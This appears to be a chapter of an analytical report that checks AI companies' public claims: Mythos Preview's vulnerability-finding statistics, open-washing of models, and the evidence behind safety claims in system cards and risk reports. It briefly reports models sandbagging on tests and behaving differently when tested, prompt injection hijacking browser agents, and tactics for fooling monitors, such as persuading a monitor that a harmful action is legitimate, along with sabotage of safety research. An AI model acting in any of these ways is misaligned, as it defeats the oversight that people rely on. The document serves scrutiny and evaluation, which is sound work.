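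Maintainers' ratings of how serious a flaw is also differ from the model's. Help Net Security reports figures compiled by Echo, which sells software security products, on 27 of the flaws that had received public identifiers and independent severity scores by May.

| Severity | Rated by the model | Rated independently |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

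The model had overrated 13 flaws and underrated one. It rated one flaw Critical, but the maintainers rated it Low because an attacker would need a privileged internal password to exploit it. The model could read the code but couldn't see how people set up and protect the software in practice.

If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, the chance of 13 or more overratings among 14 would be about 1 in 1,100. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a flaw rated Critical can only move down. Excluding the flaws rated Critical leaves six overrated and one underrated, and the chance of six or more overratings among seven is about 1 in 16. The model clearly used its top rating too freely, but it is less certain that it also inflated the lower ones.

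The larger sample in Anthropic's May update supports the same conclusion. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated High or Critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of High or Critical severity. In April, Anthropic had published a figure of 89% agreement on 198 cases, which measured something slightly different but gave a much more favorable impression.

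### How to read the 94.2%

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. It supplies the false-positive figure that Khlaaf asked for, or at least part of it. These were the totals on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
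| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Of the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, 6,009 were confirmed as real, a precision of 94.2%. If the firms had drawn those 6,376 at random, the precision of all the findings would almost certainly lie between 93.7% and 94.8%.

The outside firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic says it prioritises flaws that look severe, and Echo suspects that the firms received the best candidates. No outside firm has reviewed the other 31,590 findings, which are 83% of the total, so the overall precision depends mostly on how many of those are real.

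| Share of unreviewed findings that are real | Share of all 37,966 that are real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 80% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 99.0% |

The ledger can't rule out any row of this table, but the first is hardly credible. The overall figure would fall below half only if fewer than 41% of the unreviewed findings were real, compared with 94% of the reviewed ones. Choosing severe-looking findings for review probably wouldn't produce such a gap by itself, but choosing those to which the model assigned the highest confidence might. Anthropic could settle the matter by having the firms review 400 of the remaining findings, chosen at random. That would show the precision of the rest to within about five percentage points, and would take about 6% as much work as the firms have already done.

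The definition of "real" is also generous. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported, and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix because, for example, nobody could normally reach the faulty code. According to Stenberg, his team accepted five of a different batch of 45 AI-generated reports to curl as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be "just bugs". The precision of that batch was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if bugs count too.

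The number of fixes is a stricter measure, since maintainers don't usually change their code without a reason. Only 12% of the reported flaws had a fix by November. Some of the rest may be real but unfixed, because many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers preferred that, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

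The ledger covers several Claude models, so none of its figures measures Mythos Preview alone. Precision was 90.8% in the May 22 counts, which Help Net Security attributes entirely to Mythos Preview. The rise to 94.2% could be due to better models, easier software or a different choice of findings to review.

Outsiders can at least be confident that Anthropic isn't backdating its discoveries. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the one published earlier.

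Precision also doesn't measure how many flaws a model misses. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and a scanner reports ten, all of them real, the scanner's precision is 100%, but an attacker can still use the other 90. The share of existing flaws that a scanner finds is its recall, which nobody can calculate for ordinary software because the total number of flaws is unknown.

Researchers can measure recall on test programs whose flaws they know. XBOW did something like this and found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. If Opus had missed 50 out of 100, Mythos Preview would have missed 29. The experience with curl suggests that Mythos Preview misses flaws in real software too. In October 2026, Stenberg announced a new version that fixed one high-severity vulnerability and 21 lesser ones. Unless programmers had added them all since the spring, the model missed some in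 its first scan.

### Which claims held up

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability has held up. The AI Security Institute and XBOW both found this in their own tests, and Mozilla's fixes show that the ability carries over to real software. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" reasonably described much of the April announcement, but it no longer fits this claim.

The claim of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" was probably true, though Anthropic couldn't have shown it in April with only 198 reviewed cases. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws as severe in open-source software alone. By November, the number of confirmed findings had reached 6,009. If only a third of those were severe, that would make two thousand, and the share in May was well above a third. However, later Claude models may have found some of these flaws.

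Anthropic's larger numbers were inflated. In May it announced that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand High or Critical vulnerabilities. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, and those ratings were no more accurate than they were for open-source code, the true number was closer to six thousand. Anthropic published the figures needed for this correction, but it put the uncorrected number in the opening lines.

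Outsiders can't fully check the claim about "every major operating system and web browser". The published records include flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and the security library that Firefox uses. The ledger covers only open-source projects, so outsiders can't use it to check the claim for Windows. No one has tested whether the model surpasses "all but the most skilled humans", which would require giving the model and human experts the same code and the same amount of time. The institute's figure of 20 hours is an estimate of how long a person would need, not the result of such a test.

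Khlaaf also asked for a comparison with existing tools, but nobody has published a test that gives Mythos Preview and conventional scanners the same software and the same budget. The FFmpeg flaw shows that the model can find something automated testing missed, but Anthropic chose that example. According to Schneier and Lie, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. That suggests the gap between Mythos Preview and those models was smaller than the announcement implied, though a flaw is easier to recognise when its location is already known.

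No test can settle whether the model was too dangerous to release in April, because it wasn't released then. The evidence that it was too dangerous is much better than it was for GPT-2. OpenAI had worried about what people might do with fluent text, while the institute watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated network from start to finish. Anthropic released the model to the public in June with its hacking abilities blocked, as it had said it would, though Marcus treats that release as proof that the April warning was theatre. The remaining doubt is whether the safeguards are as strong as Anthropic says, since the institute made progress towards a general way around them in a brief initial test. After the June order cut off foreign users, Straight Arrow reported that the institute had lost access to Mythos altogether.

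## Claims that a model is open

When a company lets anyone download a model, outsiders can test it without asking permission, which they couldn't do with Mythos Preview. Meta released Llama 2 this way in 2023 and called it "the next generation of our open source large language model". In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may inspect, change and pass on the source code. Meta released Llama 2's weights, but not the data and code it had used to produce them.

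Critics use the term "open-washing" for describing a model as open or open source while withholding what others need to study or rebuild it. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 46 systems whose makers described them as open. About a third of the 40 text generators came with weights and little else.

### What a developer can release

| Part | What it lets an outsider do |
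|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model privately, keep the same version, and train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) |
| Training data | Look for test questions, private information or copyrighted work in it, and trace the model's behaviour to what it learned from |
| Training code | See how the developer filtered the data and trained the model, and repeat the process with changes |
| Documentation | Learn how the model works, what it is for and how its makers tested it |
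| Licence | Know which of these things are legal |

An experiment with OLMo, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, shows why access to training data matters. Researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), they could do this only because Ai2 had released the full training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). With only the final weights, they could have tested what the model had learned but could not have followed the learning as it happened.

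Licences are often missing or restrictive. Gabriel Toscano, a student at Duke University, analysed about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In a talk published in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), he reports that nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" had no licence, though elsewhere in the talk he puts the share at about half. He couldn't tell whether the developers had left the licence out on purpose. Some large companies write their own licences. One that Alibaba uses for its Qwen models restricts products with more than 100 million active users. Meta's Llama licence has a similar limit, and Toscano says the version for Llama 4 also bans use within the EU.

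### The 2024 definition

The Open Source Initiative is a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open source software for more than two decades. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. An open source AI system must leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer has to provide three things:

- the model's parameters, including its weights
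- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

An open-weight model may provide only the parameters. Even if a company calls only the weights "open source", the definition requires it to also provide the code used to produce them and information about the training data.

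While drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. OLMo, Google's T5 and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Llama 2 and models from xAI, Microsoft and Mistral failed. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says these results are not certifications and that the Initiative won't review AI systems. The Initiative also has no trademark on "open source", so it can't stop companies from misusing the term. If a developer claims at release that its model meets the definition, outsiders therefore have to check the claim themselves.

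### How much data the definition should demand

The definition doesn't require developers to publish all their training data. They must share any data they legally can, and say where others can find public data or buy data that is for sale. They only have to describe data they can't share, such as medical records. A hospital could use such a description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

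Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, thinks the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires too little. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he objects that the public can't reproduce the scientific process of building a system without enough of its training data. He says the Initiative refused to require more because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that this gave more influence to companies that stood to profit from the label. He wanted it to publish recommendations instead of a definition. But he isn't sure that a fair rule would require every dataset to be public and freely licensed, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

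The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Developers in the EU, for example, may train on some copyrighted material under exceptions for text and data mining, but All Things Open points out that these exceptions don't let them redistribute it. A developer who trained a model legally could therefore break the law by publishing the data.

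The two sides also disagree about what people need to modify a model. The Open Source Initiative's volunteers rated the code for training and data processing as more important than the data. That ranking is plausible for modifying a model, since someone who wants a model to write better legal letters will usually fine-tune the existing weights. It is less convincing for studying a model. If a medical model often misdiagnoses patients from one ethnic group, a good description of the data might reveal that only 3% of the records came from that group, but a researcher would probably need the records themselves to discover that half of those records had the wrong diagnosis.

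The forum post *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposes a compromise that would require developers to provide datasets but accept data that is open to access without being fully free to reuse. The dispute remains unsettled. Two early critics, Amanda Brock of the industry group OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, told FOSS Force (2025) that they hadn't changed their minds. By November 2026 the Open Source Initiative had held the first of several gatherings on the definition's future, which it describes in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

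### Scoring openness in 14 parts

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think a yes-or-no definition loses too much information. They rate models on 14 dimensions of openness, scoring each as open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0). They had been using this method since July 2023 for a public ranking of chat models, which later grew into the European Open Source AI Index, hosted at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

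The 2024 paper demonstrates the method on Llama 2 and BloomZ, a chat model from the BigScience research collaboration. These scores follow from the paper's written findings, though another reader might set a few of them half a point higher or lower.

| Dimension | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1 | 0 |
| Training data, base model | 1 | 0 |
| Weights, base model | 1 | 0.5 |
| Training data, chat version | 1 | 0 |
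| Weights, chat version | 1 | 0.5 |
| Documentation of the code | 1 | 0 |
| Description of the architecture | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preprint | 1 | 0.5 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 1 | 0 |
| Model card | 1 | 0.5 |
| Data sheet | 1 | 0 |
| Software package | 0 | 0 |
| Access through an API (a connection for other programs) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Licence | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **3** |

Llama 2 gets only half a point for each set of weights because users had to fill in a form and ask Meta for access. It gets no points for data. Meta described the base model's training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", from which a researcher can learn almost nothing. Meta trained the chat version on more than a million human judgements of which of two answers was better, and did not publish them.

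Later Llama models do little better. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) place Llama 3.3 and OLMo at opposite ends of their scale and say that both are marketed as open source but only OLMo is. The index's August 2026 list has about 120 systems and appears to run from most to least open. OLMo is fourth, and Llama 3.3 is about a dozen places from the bottom. But MobileLLM, another Meta model, is in the top fifth, and so is OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. A company's reputation for openness or secrecy is therefore a poor guide to how open any one of its models is.

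A weakness of the total score is that it counts every dimension equally. A developer that kept all its training data secret and published no data sheet, but did everything else perfectly, would score 11 out of 14. That is only 1.5 points below BloomZ, even though nobody could check what the model had learned from. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that people who care most about data should give it more weight. They also predict that companies will lobby for rules based on whatever is easiest to release.

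The index and the Open Source Initiative's definition can also give different results. BloomZ ranks third on the index, but the initiative's volunteers thought that BLOOM, the model it is based on, would meet the definition only with a different licence. BLOOM's licence forbids some harmful uses, and the definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. Someone who calls BLOOM open source may therefore be making a reasonable mistake about licensing. The label is much harder to excuse for Llama 2, which fails under both methods.

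### Lumo

Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss privacy company Proton launched in 2025, ranks last on the list. In Proton's publicity, the chatbot told users that "my code is fully open source", so that anyone could verify its privacy and security. Dingemanse (2025) found nothing open about Lumo and called it the least open "open" assistant the index had included.

Proton replied that Lumo is a service that uses open models, including a version of OLMo, and not a model itself. This objection to the score is fair, since the index's dimensions suit a single model better than a service that chooses among several. Dingemanse conceded that Lumo might not be unified enough to belong in the index.

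The reply is a weaker defence of the original claim. Dingemanse could find open source code only for Lumo's mobile and web apps. Proton had not published the standing instructions it gives the models or its method for choosing which model answers a question. An app's code can show what it sends to the company's servers, but not everything the servers do with it, so users would still have to trust Proton's promise never to train on their data.

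### Why companies want the label

One motive for calling a model open is reputation. When Meta launched Llama 3, Wired and Fortune called it open source in their headlines. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare this to fair trade coffee, which began as a way to pay farmers better and became useful marketing for Starbucks and Nestlé. They worry that companies that get credit for openness so easily will take funding and attention away from smaller groups that release everything.

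Companies also get unpaid help. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own computers. Its members fix faulty software, test models and compress them to fit on cheaper machines. When one member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions, others donated the computing power. Members knew that companies gained from this work, and most didn't mind as long as the community benefited too. They said that Meta's early release of Llama had inspired many projects that others still build on.

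The EU's AI Act also gives developers a legal reason to call their models open. It requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers of open source models are exempt if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

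The European Commission set further conditions in guidelines published in July 2025. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with more than a set number of users. The developer also can't charge for the model. The user limits in the Llama and Qwen licences should therefore disqualify the models released under them, even if their developers call them open.

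Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had warned about this exemption when it was still a draft. They feared that a company could avoid having to document the rest of a model by putting an open licence on its weights, which are the hardest part to understand. The Commission's conditions rule out restrictive licences, but a developer with an unrestricted licence can still qualify while keeping its training code and most details of its data secret.

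However, the exemption can't have started the open-washing of language models, which the index's researchers trace to Google's marketing of BERT in 2018, years before the Act was proposed. These motives also don't prove that a particular company meant to mislead. The thousands of unlicensed models that Toscano found suggest that many developers haven't thought about what "open" requires.

### Who owns the computers

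David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue in their 2023 paper *Open (for Business)* that even full release wouldn't give the public much control over AI. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, even "maximally open" models leave research and development to those with data centres and privileged access to hardware. Someone who has all of a large model's data and code still can't retrain it without thousands of expensive chips.

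Paris and Rismani (2025) make the same distinction between permission and ability in *When Openness Fails*. A licence may allow everyone to modify a model, but this is little use to people who can't afford the computing power. Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that releases every part of a model for a minority dialect. The speakers might still lack the money or expertise to adapt it, or not know that they are allowed to.

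This argument is strongest for building new models, since running an existing one can be cheap. One r/LocalLLaMA member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. That figure excludes the price of the computer, and another member estimated that Apple hardware would have to run constantly at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Still, volunteers with ordinary resources adapt models, as they did with WizardVicunaLM.

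The argument also addresses a different claim from the one in most launch posts. A company that releases everything can truthfully call its model open source, even if few people can afford to retrain it. But the ownership of the chips is a good reason to doubt a claim that the release "democratises AI".

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, one of the top five models on a leading index. Many people welcomed it as proof that open source AI was catching up with closed models. In *'Open-Washing' Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Jasser (2026) objected that K3 wasn't open source. When the article appeared, K3 wasn't even open-weight. Moonshot had promised to release the weights two days later, on July 27, and until then people could use the model only through Moonshot's own services.

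JJ Jasser, a professor at Rollins College in Florida, proposes that a model is open source only if its architecture, training code, weights and training data are all public. The licences must also allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute them without restriction. OLMo meets this standard. Jasser expected K3 to fall short even after its weights came out, because Moonshot planned to attach extra conditions to its licence and keep the data and training process secret.

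These criteria are easier to apply than the Open Source Initiative's definition, since nobody has to judge whether a description of the data is detailed enough. They are also stricter. A model trained on confidential medical records could never qualify, no matter how carefully its makers described the records.

Jasser is right that K3 didn't deserve the label "open source" in July. His article is weaker evidence that Moonshot deceived anyone, because it attributes the label to the model's defenders and quotes no statement in which the company uses it for K3. By December 2026, Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model with downloadable weights, about three months behind the best closed ones, as Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

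Jasser's concern is practical as well as semantic. The Kimi app refused to answer when he asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest. He then asked K3 to build an educational app about major protests in history, and it included England's Peasants' Revolt and Black Lives Matter but nothing from China. He admits that each was a single test and that the Kimi app may filter answers separately from the model. A teacher would want to know whether the missing events were never in the training data, or whether somebody removed or suppressed them later.

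### What people can do with weights alone

Many users need only a model's weights, not its training data. Lee and colleagues read 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, written between March 2023 and January 2025. Some members were purists about the term "open source", but others judged a release by what they could do with it. They wanted to keep their data private, avoid sudden changes by a provider, and experiment without paying for every request. One used language models in therapy and had to run them locally to protect patients.

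These users also knew what companies were withholding and discussed it openly. Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should be more precise about when open-washing misleads people. Members of r/LocalLLaMA are enthusiasts, though, so their knowledge is weak evidence of what a legislator or a newspaper reader understands by "open source". The FTC's test for deception also takes the audience's expertise into account. A claim that misleads nobody on the forum may still mislead a school that chooses a model because it believes independent experts can inspect the training data.

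Full release also has risks. A company can't take back weights it has published, and users can alter them so that the model no longer refuses any request. Some r/LocalLLaMA members want that, but these risks are a serious objection to releasing a model with dangerous abilities. They are a weaker excuse for a company that has already published its weights to withhold details of its training data, because people can remove the safeguards without those details.

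Privacy and copyright are better reasons to withhold data, and the Open Source Initiative's definition allows for both. Companies may also withhold data to avoid legal trouble, which is a less respectable reason. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion were unusually open, and outsiders who audited the datasets behind it found legal problems and deeply objectionable content. Competitors that kept their data secret avoided this scrutiny, so a developer may benefit from secrecy even when its data is no better.

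### What researchers need

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask which parts of a model researchers need for different kinds of study. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible or to produce a result others can check, such as Astra's proof about prime numbers.

Researchers need more than access to a closed product if they want to measure how well a model usually performs or compare it with another. A company can change a closed model without notice, so a published result may no longer apply. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of OpenAI's models varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A closed product may also contain hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so outsiders can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from the model. Having the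 weights solves both problems, because researchers can keep a fixed copy and run it without the rest of the product.

With K3's weights, researchers could therefore answer part of Jasser's question. If the model discussed Tiananmen Square freely when run outside Moonshot's app, the app's filter would probably have caused the refusal. If it still refused, researchers could fine-tune it to stop refusing, using examples that never mentioned the protest. If it then answered accurately, it would have learned about the events before the fine-tuning. If it still couldn't answer accurately, researchers couldn't tell from the weights whether Moonshot had removed material about the protest or never collected it.

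Outsiders who have only a model's weights also can't fully check its benchmark scores. They can rerun the developer's tests, but they can't rule out contamination, where the model was trained on the test questions. OpenAI had to prompt models to find signs that they had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. OLMo's training data is public, so a researcher can search it for the test questions.

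## Safety claims and system cards

A company's claim that its model can't help people make biological weapons is much harder to check than the model's mathematics score. Outsiders can often rerun a mathematics test, but the company may keep its weapons questions secret in case they help somebody make a weapon. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues call this an "evidential inversion", in which the safety claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce (*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, 2026).

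They didn't try to reproduce a sample of claims, so their ranking rests partly on their own judgement. They also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which AI developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 for openness about their models.

### Four kinds of safety claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues are mainly concerned with the statements companies use to justify a release, such as "The model is safe enough to release." This goes beyond a test result like "The model refused 94% of the harmful prompts in this test" because it includes a judgement about how many refusals are enough.

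*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The table below draws on both papers and uses invented examples.

| Claim | Example | What a reader needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability is absent | "The model gives no useful help with biological weapons" | The test questions or samples of them, the exact model version, how hard the testers tried to get good answers, and how people did on the same test |
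| A threshold was not crossed | "The model is below our limit for automating AI research" | The limit, the reason for it, and the test result that would have counted as crossing it |
| Safeguards suffice | "Our filters stop 99% of attempts at misuse" | The attacks that testers tried, and the attackers' skill, time and access |
| Remaining risk is low | "The risk of a catastrophe from this model is low" | Each route by which harm could happen, the evidence about each, and a reason to think that no route is missing |

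The filter in the table shows how a correct figure can mislead. If someone rewords a request 100 times and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, they have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The company's figure is accurate for a single attempt but is a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps trying.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If that would be dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel, which would publish its opinion. If even a panel couldn't see it, researchers could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or fit for release.

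The main objection is that companies could publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy that peer review gives them. That may be true of research papers, but most release claims appear in launch posts and system cards, which conferences don't review.

### What a low score can mean

A company benefits from "elicitation", the effort to find prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, when it tests the model on mathematics. It has less incentive to do this when testing for dangerous abilities, because a low score makes the model easier to release and careless testing usually produces one. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a system card often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards left on during the test.

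The GPT-6 Astra launch shows how large these effects can be. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness than with the standard one. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested a dangerous ability, a tester who used only the standard harness would have badly underestimated the danger. On ExploitBench, the public version of Astra would have scored far lower than the version OpenAI tested with its safeguards off. A low score from the public version would be evidence that the safeguards work, but it would not show what an attacker could do after getting round them.

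Small tests can miss a danger by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testers who make 20 attempts will see no successes about 36% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. If all 20 attempts fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 14%.

A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this when instructed to. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that models now distinguish tests from real use and "alter their behaviour accordingly".

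STREAM addresses these problems with a checklist. Developers should state which version they tested, which safeguards were active, how they elicited its best performance and how many times they ran the test. They should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. If a company reports a limit of 50% and a score of 48%, readers can see how close the model came, instead of having only the company's assurance that 48% is acceptable.

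McCaslin and colleagues want an independent body to see any details that would be dangerous to publish and add a statement to the report. They stress that the STREAM checklist measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could satisfy most of the checklist by perfectly describing a weak test.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company can also exaggerate its progress on safety by reporting a benchmark on which any more capable model would do better. To investigate this in *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues collected many models' scores on tests of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning. They combined the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixture that explains the most variation between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed this combined score.

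Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general ability. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and a model that knows more facts is likely to do better. A company could train a larger model in the usual way, do no extra work on safety and still announce a safety improvement. If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, the two share about 64% of their variation, so much of the safety score reflects ability.

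Some safety benchmarks had little correlation with general ability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous. Improvements on benchmarks that do correlate with general ability can still be worthwhile, because users benefit from a more truthful model however the company achieved it. But a higher score on one of these benchmarks is poor evidence that the company's safety work succeeded, or that safety is keeping up with ability.

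Critics also use "safety-washing" more broadly to mean presenting a product or company as safer than the published evidence shows. A company can do this by choosing a favorable benchmark, or by publishing reassuring principles but few results.

### Late, missing and partial reports

Some system cards are published too late to inform a model's first users. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental, according to an April 2025 TechCrunch report, but members of the public were already using the model.

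OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same April without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. This was a reasonable argument for a shorter report, since OpenAI had already tested more capable models. But OpenAI was also asking readers to accept that the model added no important new risk, without the evidence a system card would normally contain.

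By the end of 2025, companies had also begun selling agents, such as web browsers that can shop for their users. The AI Agent Index, led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge, used public information and correspondence with developers to examine 30 prominent agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the researchers judged 13 of them to have frontier levels of autonomy. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no results from outside testers for 23.

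Many agent developers rely on the safety report for the underlying model, which can't cover every danger an agent creates. For example, researchers have shown that hidden instructions on a web page can hijack a browser agent, which may have access to its user's accounts. This vulnerability depends on the agent's tools and permissions as well as the model.

The other developers may have tested their agents and kept the results private, so the index can't show that they did no testing. Staufer notes that these developers say much more about what their agents can do than about safety, and calls this imbalance "a weaker form of safety washing". "Weaker" is fair, because leaving out safety results misleads only people who assume that the results exist and are good.

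The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, grades whole companies. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents and a survey of the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models reached certain danger levels.

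The grades partly measure how willing companies are to talk. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, and all three that failed were among those four. Several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, so they may weigh the evidence differently from other experts. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. Some can, but people who want to misuse an open-weight model can leave the safeguards out. The finding about weakened promises is better evidence than the letter grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a company's policy.

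### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. A document written purely as marketing would be unlikely to include either disclosure.

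The rating is a claim that remaining risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports it with eight narrower claims, and much of the argument depends on these five:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is expected to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely.
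- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is expected to do little harm.
- Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or the kind that appears only in certain situations.

Three researchers from the nonprofit METR reviewed this argument at Anthropic's request. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions.

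They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 15, 2026. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

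The reason a model's risk is low matters because models change. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, every improvement in its abilities makes it less safe. Good safeguards could keep working for at least some later models.

A method that can't detect high risk provides little evidence of low risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's method returns a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 58% confident that the risk is low after seeing a "low" rating. The rating can be correct even though the evidence for it is weak.

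In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes the reviewers' objections to several steps of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The reviewers thought the benchmark was a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because it missed some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models have since used such tactics in real incidents. Some incidents also fitted a description of the severe, situation-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely.

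The most serious finding for readers of the public report is that Anthropic's deletions made it more reassuring than the company's own evidence supported. The private version included past examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two routes to harm, both involving sabotage of safety research, were riskier than the public evidence suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. Security concerns may have justified some of the deletions, but the reviewers recommended publishing four of the deleted items. They also wanted testers to attack the whole monitoring system to find gaps.

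These findings partly support the charge of deception. The headline claim was probably true, and METR found no sign that Anthropic had invented its evidence. But the published evidence was too weak to support the claim, and Anthropic left out facts that would have made readers less confident.

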